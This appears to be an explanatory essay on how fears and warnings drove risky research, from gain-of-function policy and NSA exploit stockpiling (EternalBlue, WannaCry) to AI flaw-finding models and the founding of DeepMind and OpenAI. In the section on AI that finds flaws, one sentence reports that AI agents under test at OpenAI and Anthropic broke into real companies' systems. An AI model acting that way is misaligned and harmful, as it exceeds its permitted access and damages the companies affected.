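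Wain-Hobson, in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, welcomes the policy and reads it as a ban on experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. It may be less strict than that, because a footnote requires officials to weigh possible benefits for vaccines and drugs against the harm, and supporters of the ferret experiments claimed such benefits. In *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (Reardon, 2026), Lipsitch said that officials could apply the policy in ways ranging "from too permissive to too restrictive". ASM (2026), the American microbiologists' society, fears it will be too restrictive and warns that the ban will make it harder to respond to outbreaks.

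Much depended on guidance that the agencies still had to write. The policy gives them 120 days in one passage and 180 in another, so the deadline is either mid-November 2026 or mid-January 2027. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), projects already flagged as possibly dangerous would remain paused until the guidance and the review body were in place. Jones Day's summary of the policy, dated 17 November (2026), mentioned no such guidance. The ban also does not cover privately funded research, and extending it would require further action by regulators or Congress.

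### Whether fear paid for the work

The rise in biodefence spending after 2001 is unlikely to have happened without the attacks. Even if the budget had doubled by 2005 anyway, to about $830 million, that would account for only 11% of the $7.6 billion. But the anthrax letters were an attack rather than a warning, so most of this money is weak evidence about the effects of warnings. The secret projects are better evidence because they began before the letters. Officials had heard from Soviet defectors and United Nations inspectors what other countries had built, and they responded by building small versions of some of it. Those reports were largely accurate, unlike the fears about Germany.

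How much later the ferret experiments would have happened depends on which event we remove from the history. In November 2005, after two years of warnings about H5N1, Bush asked Congress for $7.1 billion to prepare for pandemic influenza. Fouchier's money came through a network of influenza centres that NIH set up in 2007. Without the warnings, there would have been much less money for such work, and the experiments might have come several years later, though someone would probably have done them eventually out of scientific curiosity. CDC scientists had already tried to produce a transmissible H5N1 hybrid and reported in 2006 that they had failed. Cancelling only Fouchier's project would have delayed such results very little, because Kawaoka had a similar one within months.

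Critics' warnings, by contrast, delayed the research. Influenza researchers stopped for a year in 2012, and the later American funding pause lasted another 38 months for the projects it covered. Those projects may have lost as much time as fear of a pandemic had saved. The delay was not worldwide. In 2013, a year before the American pause, a laboratory in Harbin, China, published its own hybrids of H5N1 and the 2009 pandemic virus, some of which spread through the air between guinea pigs. Patnaik (2026), in *Beyond Fauci*, observes that oversight is still overwhelmingly national, so other governments can keep funding experiments that the United States has given up.

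## Cyber defence as a reason for offensive tools, 1997 to 2026

Biodefence researchers had to make a dangerous organism before they could study it, whereas in computer security anyone who finds a weakness can either repair it or use it to break in. Governments that feared attacks on their own networks therefore had a reason to collect ways to attack other people's.

### From an exercise to a command

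In June 1997 the American military held an exercise called Eligible Receiver 97. A team from the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, attacked Defense Department networks with software anyone could find on the internet. The team got into many of the networks within days. Documents posted by the National Security Archive (2018) show that the organisers added mock terrorist attacks, hostage seizures and commando raids to demonstrate how much harm an enemy might do.

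Eight months later, real intruders entered military computers while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq. Some officials suspected Iraq, but the culprits were two teenagers in California and a young Israeli. A Department of Defense briefing concluded that the intrusions confirmed the exercise's findings and that the military still had no effective warning system.

At the end of 1998 the Pentagon set up a joint task force to defend its networks. Within about three years the task force was also responsible for attack, and its successors became Cyber Command in 2010. The exercise probably sped this up by eight months at most, because the intrusions of 1998 would have exposed the same weaknesses. It also can't have started American work on attack, because Defense Secretary William Cohen had authorised the NSA in March 1997, three months before the exercise, to develop ways of attacking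 computer networks.

The best-known warning came in October 2012, when Defense Secretary Leon Panetta told business leaders that the United States could face a "cyber Pearl Harbor", in which attackers might derail trains, contaminate water and cut off power. He mentioned a recent attack that had disabled about 30,000 computers at Saudi Arabia's state oil company. American officials blamed Iran for that attack. Stuxnet, a program that journalists have traced to the United States and Israel, had earlier damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges. Panetta may therefore have been warning partly about retaliation for an American attack.

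Cyber Command was already two years old when he gave the speech, so the speech did not lead to its creation, but it may have helped the command grow. Around that time officials approved an increase in its forces from about 900 people to 4,900, though planning had begun before the speech. By 2018 the forces numbered about 6,200. In the same month as the speech, Barack Obama signed a secret directive ordering officials to draw up a list of foreign targets, which suggests that the government needed little persuading.

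In 2018 the Pentagon adopted a doctrine called "defend forward". American operators would enter opponents' networks to disrupt attacks at their source instead of waiting for them. Donald Trump loosened the rules for approving such operations that August.

This doctrine makes the security dilemma worse. Operators often have to break into a network months before they use that access, so someone who has broken in to watch for attacks looks much like someone preparing one. American officials found the Chinese hackers they call Volt Typhoon inside American infrastructure, and treat them as saboteurs preparing for war. Chinese officials who find Americans in their networks have no more reason than American officials do to accept a defensive explanation.

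In September 2026, eight years after the military gained its wider authority, Katie Sutton, the Pentagon's head of cyber policy, said that commanders were requesting far more operations than the forces could carry out (Otto, 2026, *Pentagon cyber chief*).

### One flaw, two uses

A *zero-day vulnerability* is a software flaw that the software's maker doesn't know about. An *exploit* is a program or method that takes advantage of a flaw. If the NSA reports a zero-day to the maker, the repair protects Americans but also the foreign governments that the NSA spies on. If the NSA keeps the flaw secret so it can use it for spying, Americans who use the software remain exposed.

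Codebreakers had less of this problem when each country used its own cipher machines. An American agency could break a Soviet machine without leaving any American user at risk. Today the same versions of Windows run in American hospitals and Russian ministries.

### How the American government decides

The Obama administration set up the Vulnerabilities Equities Process to make these choices. "Equities" here means the interests that different agencies have in a flaw. The first detailed public account is the White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), a charter that favours disclosure "absent a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw. It works as follows:

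1. An agency that finds a flaw which is new and not publicly known reports it to the process's secretariat, and recommends either disclosing or restricting it.
2. The secretariat tells the other agencies within one business day and asks whether they have a stake.
3. Agencies with a stake have five business days to agree or object. If one objects, technical experts try to settle the matter within another seven.
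4. If they fail, the Equities Review Board decides. It represents ten departments and agencies, including Defense, Homeland Security, Commerce, State and the CIA, and a White House official leads the process.
5. The board tries to reach consensus and otherwise votes. An agency that loses can appeal through the National Security Council.
6. If the decision is to disclose, an agency tells the maker, within seven business days where possible. If the decision is to restrict, the board looks at the flaw again every year.

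The board weighs four groups of considerations. The defensive ones include how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether users would install a repair. The case for keeping the flaw secret depends on its value for spying, policing or military operations, and on whether the agencies have another way to get the same information. The other two groups are the effects on American companies and on relations with other countries. The board can also choose a middle course, such as telling users how to protect themselves without revealing the flaw.

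Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes* (2017) points out that the NSA runs the secretariat. The NSA is also one of the agencies most likely to want to keep a flaw secret. The policy has exceptions for sensitive operations and for agreements with partners, who can include companies that sell flaws to governments, and the details are classified.

The government publishes very little about individual decisions. The charter provides for an annual report with at least an unclassified summary. The intelligence agencies' report for 2023 counted 39 disclosed flaws, including ten that the agencies had earlier decided to keep, but did not give the number they still held. Without that number, outsiders cannot tell whether the process really favours disclosure.

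### How long a secret flaw survives

The case for keeping a flaw secret depends heavily on how soon somebody else will find it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for RAND, used rare data on this question. According to the Benton Institute's *Malware Attacks Used by US Government Retain Potency for Many Years*, its roughly 200 zero-days came from a company that sells them to governments and other customers. The flaws dated from 2002 to 2016, and 40% were still unknown to the public, according to the Federal Times.

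On average, an exploit lasted 6.9 years before someone disclosed the flaw or a software update happened to remove it. A quarter lasted less than about 1.5 years, and another quarter lasted more than 9.5 years (SiliconANGLE, *Rand finds that unknown ‘zero-day’ flaws hang around a long time*, 2017). Severe flaws did not disappear sooner than minor ones, according to The Intercept (2017), so an agency cannot easily predict which of its exploits will last.

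Ablon and Bogart also estimated that other people find only 5.7% of a stockpile within a year, a figure repeated in G5 Cyber Security's *Zero-Day Facts of Life Revealed in RAND Study*. This makes any one flaw look fairly safe to keep. But for an agency with 100 flaws, if the discoveries are independent, the chance that nobody else finds any of them in a year is

0.943¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.3%.

It should expect others to find about six, without knowing which.

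Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris reached a much higher figure the same year, after examining more than 4,300 flaws in products such as web browsers and Android phones. They found that two or more people had independently discovered 15% to 20% of the flaws within a year. The chance that someone else finds a particular flaw within five years is 25% at an annual rate of 5.7%, and 61% at 17%.

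Much of the difference comes from the samples. The Harvard researchers counted flaws that people had reported to software makers, often in products where many hunters compete for rewards. Such flaws are probably easier to find than those a specialist company has kept for sale. Neither group could count discoveries by foreign spies, who don't announce them. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* raises this objection to the RAND figures and warns that RAND's collection was small and may have been unusual. In the conference panel *Bug Collisions Meet Government Vulnerability Disclosure* (Herr, Ablon and colleagues, 2017), Ablon described the public research as sparse.

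### EternalBlue

Both studies also leave out theft, which is how the NSA lost EternalBlue, its most notorious exploit. EternalBlue used a flaw in the part of Windows that shares files between computers. Former officials told The Washington Post in 2017 that the NSA had used it for more than five years, that it produced remarkable intelligence, and that some of them had worried about what would happen if it leaked. No public record shows whether the flaw went through the equities process.

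A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools in August 2016. The NSA warned Microsoft about a Windows flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited, and Microsoft issued a fix on 14 March 2017. The group published EternalBlue a month later. On 12 May a program called WannaCry used it to spread to more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, locking their files and demanding payment. It disrupted hospitals across England. The American and British governments blamed North Korea. On 27 June Russian military hackers released another program, NotPetya, through Ukrainian accounting software, and it spread to companies around the world. Flashpoint (2017) links the rapid spread of both programs to the Windows flaw.

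Estimates of WannaCry's cost range from $4 billion to $8 billion, and the White House put NotPetya's at about $10 billion. The NSA was only partly responsible for this damage. Microsoft had released its patch 59 days before WannaCry and 105 days before NotPetya, but many victims had not installed it. NotPetya could also use stolen passwords to spread to computers that had the patch.

But the leak clearly made WannaCry worse. Earlier versions, which relied on stolen passwords, had infected few computers. If the NSA had reported the flaw in 2012, most organisations would have had years to install the patch or replace their machines. North Korean and Russian hackers would have needed another way to spread their programs so fast.

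A theft is worse than a rediscovery because it can expose a whole stockpile at once. An agency that relied on a 5.7% annual risk of rediscovery for each flaw would not have accounted for this danger.

The White House released its charter for using and disclosing security vulnerabilities five months after NotPetya. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) treats it as a response to demands for openness after the Shadow Brokers' leak, and The Washington Times (2017) also mentions the attacks that followed. The disaster made officials explain how they decided which flaws to disclose, but they continued to keep some secret.

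### The case for keeping flaws

Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator who published the charter, had run the NSA's hacking unit. The National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017) summarises his view that some flaws let the government pursue "extremely capable actors whose actions might otherwise go undiscovered and unchecked". This is partly a defensive argument, because an agency inside a foreign hacking group's network may learn of an attack in time to stop it.

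Defenders of the practice add that others would still have flaws to exploit if the NSA disclosed its own. Since 2021 China has required companies to report flaws in their products to its government within 48 hours of learning of them. If the NSA reports a flaw to a company covered by this rule, Chinese officials may learn of it before the company fixes it.

The agencies also argue that they keep few flaws secret. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review. That figure is less reassuring without the total number of flaws, the seriousness of the remaining 9%, and how long the agency had used the others before disclosing them.

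The agencies' argument is convincing when a flaw exposes few Americans and gives access to an important target. It is much weaker for a flaw like EternalBlue, which affected a large share of the world's computers. The intelligence gained from EternalBlue may still have prevented serious harm, but it is secret, so nobody outside the government can compare its value with the billions of dollars in damage.

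### AI that finds flaws in quantity

Until 2026 both attackers and defenders depended on a small number of people skilled enough to find serious software flaws. In April the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that could find and exploit such flaws largely by itself. Anthropic did not release it to the public but gave selected companies access through Project Glasswing. At a June hearing of a House cybersecurity subcommittee, the chairman, Andy Ogles, said that about 50 large companies had received the model so that they could fix flaws before America's adversaries found them (transcript in Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*).

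OpenAI, its main competitor, adopted a similar policy for GPT-6 Astra in September. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests, but vetted defenders can use the model with fewer restrictions through a programme called Daybreak.

The argument for doing this is that if AI can find flaws cheaply, criminals and hostile governments will soon have a model that does so, and defenders need one first. Federal News Network's *The AI arms race everyone's ignoring* (2026), a commentary from a security firm, describes a race with China in which "only one side has a strategy". Part of its evidence is a forecast that China's market for AI security products will grow 37-fold by 2030, but spending on security products is weak evidence of a government's plans for attack. Google's report that groups linked to China and North Korea were pursuing AI for finding flaws is better evidence.

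Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* reports that Glasswing's members found more than 129,000 verified flaws between April and July, some of which had gone unnoticed for years. British government departments used frontier models to find and patch over 400 flaws in their own systems, according to *UK Government Finds 400+ Vulnerabilities in AI Hackathons* (Muncaster, 2026).

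Finding a flaw protects nobody until users install a patch. According to Federal News Network's commentary, less than 1% of the flaws Mythos discovered had been fully patched by June. Bloomberg's editors, who are more hopeful, cite a study in which companies had fully patched only 26% of the flaws that attackers were known to be using. Publishing a patch also helps attackers, who can study it to find the flaw.

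Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026) summarises the Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026). Monthly disclosures of software flaws rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August. Google saw attackers use only 0.23% of the flaws disclosed that year, but they used 141 in eight months, compared with 127 in all of 2025. Attacks on flaws that were already public rose from fewer than three a month to more than six, and attacks on zero-days rose from eight a month to eleven. AI may have contributed to both the discoveries and the attacks, though the totals cannot show how much.

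The most serious test so far came in October, with two flaws in PHP, the language behind most of the world's websites. Researchers using OpenAI's and other models had found the flaws and reported them privately in August, which gave the maintainers two months to prepare a repair, as early access is supposed to do. But Amazon saw someone try to exploit the flaws four days before the announcement, according to Hindustan Times' *AI Saves the Day—and Could Bring Doom Tomorrow*. The NSA told organisations that could not repair their sites immediately to take them offline, and several European governments did so. Attackers were breaking into systems within days.

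Reuters' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say* reports that specialists agreed defenders would have less time but disagreed about what comes next. Daniel Stenberg, who leads development of the file-transfer tool curl, thought many of the flaws AI finds are too exotic for attackers to use easily. In AFP's *'Tech debt coming due': AI-found flaw signals chaos ahead* (2026), Michael Daniel, formerly Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, said he expected a chaotic period followed by safer software, as developers start to check programs with AI before releasing them.

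Fear of rivals probably did little to create these abilities. A model that writes and understands code well will also be good at finding mistakes in it, so companies competing to sell coding assistants would have developed these abilities anyway. The warnings had more effect on who got the models first. They brought forward access for defenders and governments. They also delayed public access, especially after AI agents being tested at OpenAI and Anthropic broke into real companies' systems.

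### Who counts as a defender

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed the order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It set up a voluntary arrangement under which developers can give the government a powerful model up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. The director of the NSA uses a classified test to decide which models are powerful enough to qualify. The government also helps to choose the partners.

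The NSA, which collects flaws for spying, may therefore get each new model a month before the companies that would repair the flaws it finds. The order does not mention the equities process, although flaws that agencies discover with these models should fall under it. In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, Hickok (2026) objects that an intelligence agency can judge models in secret and influence who gets them, and that no public summary is required. Secrecy has a reasonable purpose, since a published test would show adversaries what the government can detect, but it also hides any conflict between the NSA's two jobs.

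In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that the White House had begun to decide which organisations got early access. An official denied that the White House approved releases. In October, Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) noted that the government had still not published the framework. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described companies competing for places in a programme whose rules they did not understand.

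The same order created Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for software flaws found by AI. It checks reports, removes duplicates and passes confirmed flaws to the software's makers (Mondaq, *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*). Experts told Geller (*AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges*, 2026) that the government had promised too much, though Gold Eagle could help organisations decide what to repair first. That may be its most useful function, because an official said in October that it was preparing for hundreds of thousands of cases and that most flaws "can be safely ignored" (MeriTalk, *CISA Official*).

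### Offence grows alongside defence

Meanwhile the government was expanding its offensive work. Cyber Command asked for $5 million for AI in cyber operations in fiscal 2026 and $138 million in fiscal 2027, almost 28 times as much, according to *Cyber Command turns to veteran of intelligence agencies for top AI role* (Matishak, 2026). The reason given in the budget documents is the need to spot malicious activity and respond faster than people can. In September, *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that officials had previewed a Pentagon strategy that emphasised offensive operations.

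On 12 August Trump authorised vetted private companies to take part in cyberattacks on foreign criminal groups under government direction. Coker (2026), in *Trump Authorizes Private Sector Participation in Offensive Cyber Operations*, describes warnings that companies might hit the wrong target or provoke retaliation. Fair Observer's *Why Cyber Privateering Threatens Geopolitical Stability* points to a Chinese law on mobilising civilians, which Beijing revised 16 days after Trump's decision. The timing is poor evidence that China was reacting to that decision, because governments rarely draft and pass such a law in two weeks.

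AI could reduce the value of keeping flaws secret. At RAND's rate of 5.7% a year, other people would find half of a stockpile in about twelve years. If AI raised the rate to 50%, they would find half in one year. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) raises this possibility, and *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) argues that the coming flood of flaws requires changes to the equities process. If other people soon find the flaws an agency holds, the agency has less reason to keep them secret, but it also has a reason to use them sooner and to buy AI that finds replacements.

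The policy changes since October have mostly concerned defence. Fixes for flaws found by AI led to outages at banks, airlines and federal agencies, and in November the White House replaced its national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. The White House then lifted hiring limits at the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps to protect civilian networks. Townhall's *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (2026) reports plans for 200 essential staff and at least 400 more. This partly reversed earlier cuts of about a third of the agency's workforce.

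On 2 December the cyber director's office, the NSA and CISA jointly warned of risks to cryptography, the mathematics that keeps online messages and payments private. According to The Paypers' *ONCD, NSA, and CISA flag SI risks to cryptography* (2026), AI companies had made discoveries that affected some systems in use, but the agencies saw no immediate and widespread threat. The agencies expected criminals and adversaries to gain similar abilities, and urged companies to upgrade their encryption faster. Unlike a stock of secret flaws, better encryption protects its users without giving anyone a new way to attack.

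## Early AI programmes started from fear, 1981 to 2022

In the early 1980s Western governments funded large AI programmes after hearing that Japan was about to overtake them in computing. They feared not having intelligent machines, and hardly anyone in charge worried about what such machines might do. Thirty years later, people who did worry about that helped found DeepMind and OpenAI, which became two of the leading AI companies.

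### Japan's Fifth Generation

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) presented plans for a "fifth generation" of computers at a conference in Tokyo. The new machines would run many processors at once and use *logic programming*, in which a programmer writes down facts and rules and the computer proves what follows from them. Workstations of the time could make about 100,000 logical inferences a second, and MITI wanted between 100 million and a billion.

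MITI partly meant the project to answer the charge that Japan lived off foreign ideas. It promised to make the results available abroad, and Japan invited Britain to take part. Many Western engineers and officials saw the project as a threat, because Japanese makers of cars and memory chips had already taken markets from Western companies.

The best-known warning was *The Fifth Generation* (1983), by the Stanford computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck. They told Americans that Japan might dominate the computer industry, and called for a national centre to compete. Feigenbaum had pioneered expert systems, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists, but he also had something to gain because he had helped to found companies that sold them.

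### What the West spent, and why

The United States responded with the Strategic Computing Initiative, run by the military research agency created after Sputnik, by then called DARPA. Its 1983 plan asked for $600 million over five years, and the Defense Department eventually spent about $1 billion over ten. Britain's Alvey programme had a budget of £350 million, with £200 million from the government and the rest from industry. The European Community planned to spend 1.5 billion ECU, its unit of account, on the first five years of ESPRIT, a joint research programme in information technology, with companies paying half. American computer companies set up their own research consortium, and Sweden founded an institute of computer science.

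Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book came too late to prompt most of these programmes. A British government mission had attended the Tokyo conference, and a committee under John Alvey of British Telecom proposed the national programme in 1982. ESPRIT grew out of talks between the European Commission and twelve large electronics companies. Those talks had begun before the conference, and the companies were at least as worried about IBM as about Japan.

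DARPA had paid for AI research since the 1960s, and its officials were already planning a large new effort in 1982. They chose three military projects to demonstrate the technology: a driverless land vehicle, an assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help the Navy plan battles. None of these would have helped American companies compete with Japanese ones in selling computers, which suggests that the officials had their own reasons for the programme and used competition from Japan to win over Congress.

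Fear of Japan probably mattered most in Britain, where AI researchers had been short of money since a damning official report in 1973. But the British government had reason to act anyway, because the country's main computer maker, ICL, was in such trouble that it had turned to Fujitsu for help. The Japanese announcement probably brought American and British funding forward by a year or two and increased it, but had less effect on ESPRIT.

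### How the programmes ended

The Japanese project was much smaller than its rivals believed. Western reports put its budget at about $850 million, assuming that Japanese companies would match the government's money. The companies lent researchers but did not match the funds, and by 1994 the project had cost a little under ¥57 billion, or about $320 million. IBM spent six and a half times that amount on research in 1982 alone.

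The researchers built five working parallel computers and made real contributions to logic programming. But ordinary processors improved so quickly that cheap workstations soon outperformed specialised machines, and hardly anyone wanted software written for the specialised ones. In 1992 MITI offered the software free to anyone. It then stopped funding large computer research projects.

None of the Western programmes produced a thinking machine either. DARPA's vehicle drove about a kilometre of road at walking pace in 1985, and the agency cut its spending on AI sharply two years later. Alvey and ESPRIT got companies and universities to work together, but did not bring European computer makers level with IBM or their Japanese competitors.

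The race may not have advanced AI overall, because disappointment with expert systems made funding scarce for years. One useful result came from Carnegie Mellon University, where DARPA was also funding driverless vehicles. In 1989 a researcher there taught a van to steer using a small neural network, a program that learns from examples instead of following written rules. Neural networks later became the basis of modern AI, but at the time they were a minor part of what governments thought they were racing to build.

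### Danger as a recruiting question at DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010 to build *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), an AI that can do practically any intellectual task a person can. Legg already thought AGI could be disastrous. In a 2011 interview on the forum LessWrong, he ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, ahead of an engineered pathogen.

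He told TIME that he often talked to people about how soon AGI might arrive and the risks it could pose, to "see how they react to it". Many found the subject "completely bonkers", and he wanted colleagues who could think about it calmly. Talking about his worry helped him choose people to build the technology, because anyone who took the danger seriously also believed that AGI was possible.

People who warned about AI also helped DeepMind raise money. In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded the organisation now called MIRI to speed up the development of AI. Within a few years he came to fear a disaster from *superintelligence*, AI that far exceeds human ability in nearly all intellectual work, and MIRI began working to prevent one. Hassabis and Legg met Peter Thiel through MIRI's 2010 conference, and he became DeepMind's first major investor. Elon Musk also invested, and later said he had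 wanted to keep an eye on the technology.

Hassabis, however, was not motivated by danger. TIME's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI in the Military* describes AGI as his life's goal, one that needs computing power only a few companies have. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, and Hassabis obtained a promise that Google would never use its AI for military purposes. The promise lasted about ten years. He would probably have tried to build AGI even if nobody had warned about it, though he might have had more trouble finding his first investors.

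### Altman's message to Musk

By 2015 Musk and Sam Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, had both publicly called AI a threat to humanity. Musk had read *Superintelligence* (2014), in which Bostrom argued that a superintelligent system might be impossible to control, and had written that AI was potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons.

Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces a message Altman sent Musk on 25 May 2015. Altman had been wondering whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and thought the answer was "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". He asked whether Y Combinator should start a "Manhattan Project for AI", owned by a nonprofit for the benefit of the world, with start-up-style pay.

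The conclusion doesn't follow from the premise. Even if somebody is bound to build AI eventually, a new competitor can change when that happens and how carefully everyone works. Suppose that Google alone would build AGI with a 20% chance of disaster. A more careful laboratory would have a 10% chance, and would get there first half the time. The average risk falls to

0.5 × 10% + 0.5 × 20% = 15%.

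But if competition makes both of them hurry and adds six percentage points to each figure, the average is 21%, slightly worse than if the careful laboratory had never existed. Altman's plan could still have been right, depending on how much safer his laboratory would be and how much it would speed up Google, but he mentioned neither in his message.

Concern about safety affected the early plans. In June Altman told Musk that safety should be "a first-class requirement". In a November email that OpenAI later published, he proposed a rule requiring the board's consent before anyone released technology that might endanger humanity. Mint's *Elon Musk vs Sam Altman Day 2* quotes a promise of "open source technology for the public benefit" from a founding document.

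Musk gave his account in April 2026, at the trial of his 2024 lawsuit accusing OpenAI of abandoning its charitable purpose. He testified that Google's co-founder Larry Page had said it would be fine for AI to wipe out humanity as long as the AI survived, and had called him a "speciesist" for objecting. Musk said this was why OpenAI existed, according to The Indian Express' *Elon Musk says OpenAI abandoned ‘charity’ mission*. Gold, Delouya and Maruf's *Takeaways from day 1 of the Elon Musk and Sam Altman trial* (2026) reports a different account from OpenAI's lawyer, who said that Musk had himself pushed for a for-profit company, had left when he could not control it, and was now suing to damage a competitor. The jury rejected Musk's suit in May, according to Tabios's *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026).

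The emails are better evidence than the testimony, because they date from before the founders fell out. They show that fear of Google, and of DeepMind in particular, was real and affected decisions from the start. Musk insisted on announcing $1 billion in funding instead of $100 million, to avoid "sounding hopeless" beside Google and Facebook. Donors eventually gave less than $150 million. When Altman heard that DeepMind planned to make counteroffers to his recruits, OpenAI raised their salaries from $175,000 to $275,000. In February 2016 Musk wrote that it was "far better to overestimate than underestimate competitors", and that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

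That fear became a reason to change the organisation. By 2017 Musk and the other founders wanted far more money for computers than they thought donations could supply. In July Musk forwarded an article about China's plans for AI as perhaps another reason "to change course", and Greg Brockman, a co-founder, replied that OpenAI should become a for-profit company and eventually a government project. The founders argued over control. Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, reminded Musk that he feared an AI dictatorship under Hassabis, and objected that his proposal could make him a dictator too. Musk left the board in February 2018. According to The Indian Express's *$30B stake, Sam Altman ties*, Brockman testified that Musk thought OpenAI had a "0% chance" of reaching AGI first and wanted to build a competitor to DeepMind at Tesla.

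### Ambition, money and deep learning

Much of this might have happened without any warnings about superintelligence. In 2012 Sutskever and two colleagues in Toronto entered a neural network in a contest to label photographs. It got 15% wrong, against 26% for the next best entry. Google bought their company within months. Facebook opened an AI laboratory in 2013, and by early 2016 it was paying $800,000 a year to one researcher whom OpenAI hoped to hire. These companies wanted better products, and they would have kept hiring researchers and buying computers even if OpenAI had never existed.

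Sutskever's emails suggest that he expected a great scientific discovery. He wrote in 2017 that the earliest and simplest ideas about neural networks had been right and had only needed modern hardware. Money was also a motive, though the clearest evidence comes from after OpenAI's founding. Atkins's *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'* (2026) takes its title from a question Brockman wrote in his journal in 2017, days after he told Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit. By 2026, Brockman's stake in OpenAI was worth almost $30 billion.

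Even so, it seems that OpenAI would not have taken the form it did without the warnings. Researchers who wanted money could have earned more at Facebook, and Musk was already running two demanding companies. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to accelerate AGI, by getting many people interested in it, helping DeepMind get funding and being critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but as a co-founder of OpenAI he was in a position to know why it was started.

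It is harder to judge how much sooner AI advanced as a result. Google researchers published the transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, in 2017. OpenAI then put more effort than others into making such models larger, and released ChatGPT in November 2022. Google already had a comparable chatbot but had not released it to the public. Anthropic had one too, but people who had left OpenAI, largely over safety, founded the company in 2021, so its chatbot is hardly evidence of what would have happened without OpenAI.

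OpenAI plausibly brought capable public chatbots forward by one to two years. If there is a 60% chance that nobody would have founded a similar laboratory without the fear of superintelligence, the expected acceleration from that fear is between 0.6 and 1.2 years. On these guesses, the effect is several times larger than the month or two that Einstein's letter may have gained. *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (The News International, 2026) reports that Musk, who owns a competing AI company, said that founding OpenAI, and Anthropic's later split from it, unintentionally accelerated the race he had hoped to slow.

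### Where the argument matched 1939

Altman reasoned much as Szilard had in the summer of 1939. Both thought a technology was dangerous and that others would develop it regardless, so both concluded that more responsible people should build it first. Both judged the rival mainly by its talent and resources, and in each case people who feared the technology went on to work on it.

Szilard feared a government that was about to start a world war, while Altman feared an American company subject to the same laws as his own. Germany soon gave up on a bomb, so the Americans had no competitor. Google, however, was ahead in AI and was trying to build AGI, so OpenAI's founders were right about the competition, whether or not they responded to it well.

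Szilard also spent months trying to persuade physicists to keep their results secret before he turned to a government. Altman and Musk had discussed a public letter in favour of regulation, but in June 2015 Altman suggested holding it until the laboratory had started. OpenAI then published much of its research. In January 2018 Andrej Karpathy, who had moved from OpenAI to Tesla, warned Musk that publishing might be "making things worse", because Google could copy any advance and apply it on a larger scale.

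An American bomb could at least deter a German one, but an AI that its makers cannot control would be dangerous whoever built it. OpenAI's founders understood this. Brockman wrote to Musk that month, "It doesn't matter who wins if everyone dies." In April OpenAI promised in its charter to stop competing with any safety-conscious project that came close to AGI first, and to help it instead.

Szilard also needed a president to act, and more than two years passed between Einstein's letter and Roosevelt's decision to expand the work. Altman needed only a few rich people and some willing researchers. Musk answered Altman's message within two hours, and they announced OpenAI 200 days later.

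## Warnings about AI and the response of states and companies, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI released GPT-4, the most capable language model of its day, on 14 March 2023. Eight days later the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with catastrophic risks, published an open letter asking all AI laboratories to pause training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter asked governments to impose the pause if the laboratories refused. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks.

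No company paused. Sam Altman said in April that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but nothing suggests that the letter was the reason. Musk had registered a competitor, xAI, about two weeks before the letter appeared, and he launched it in July. As in 2015, he was warning about the technology while paying to build it.

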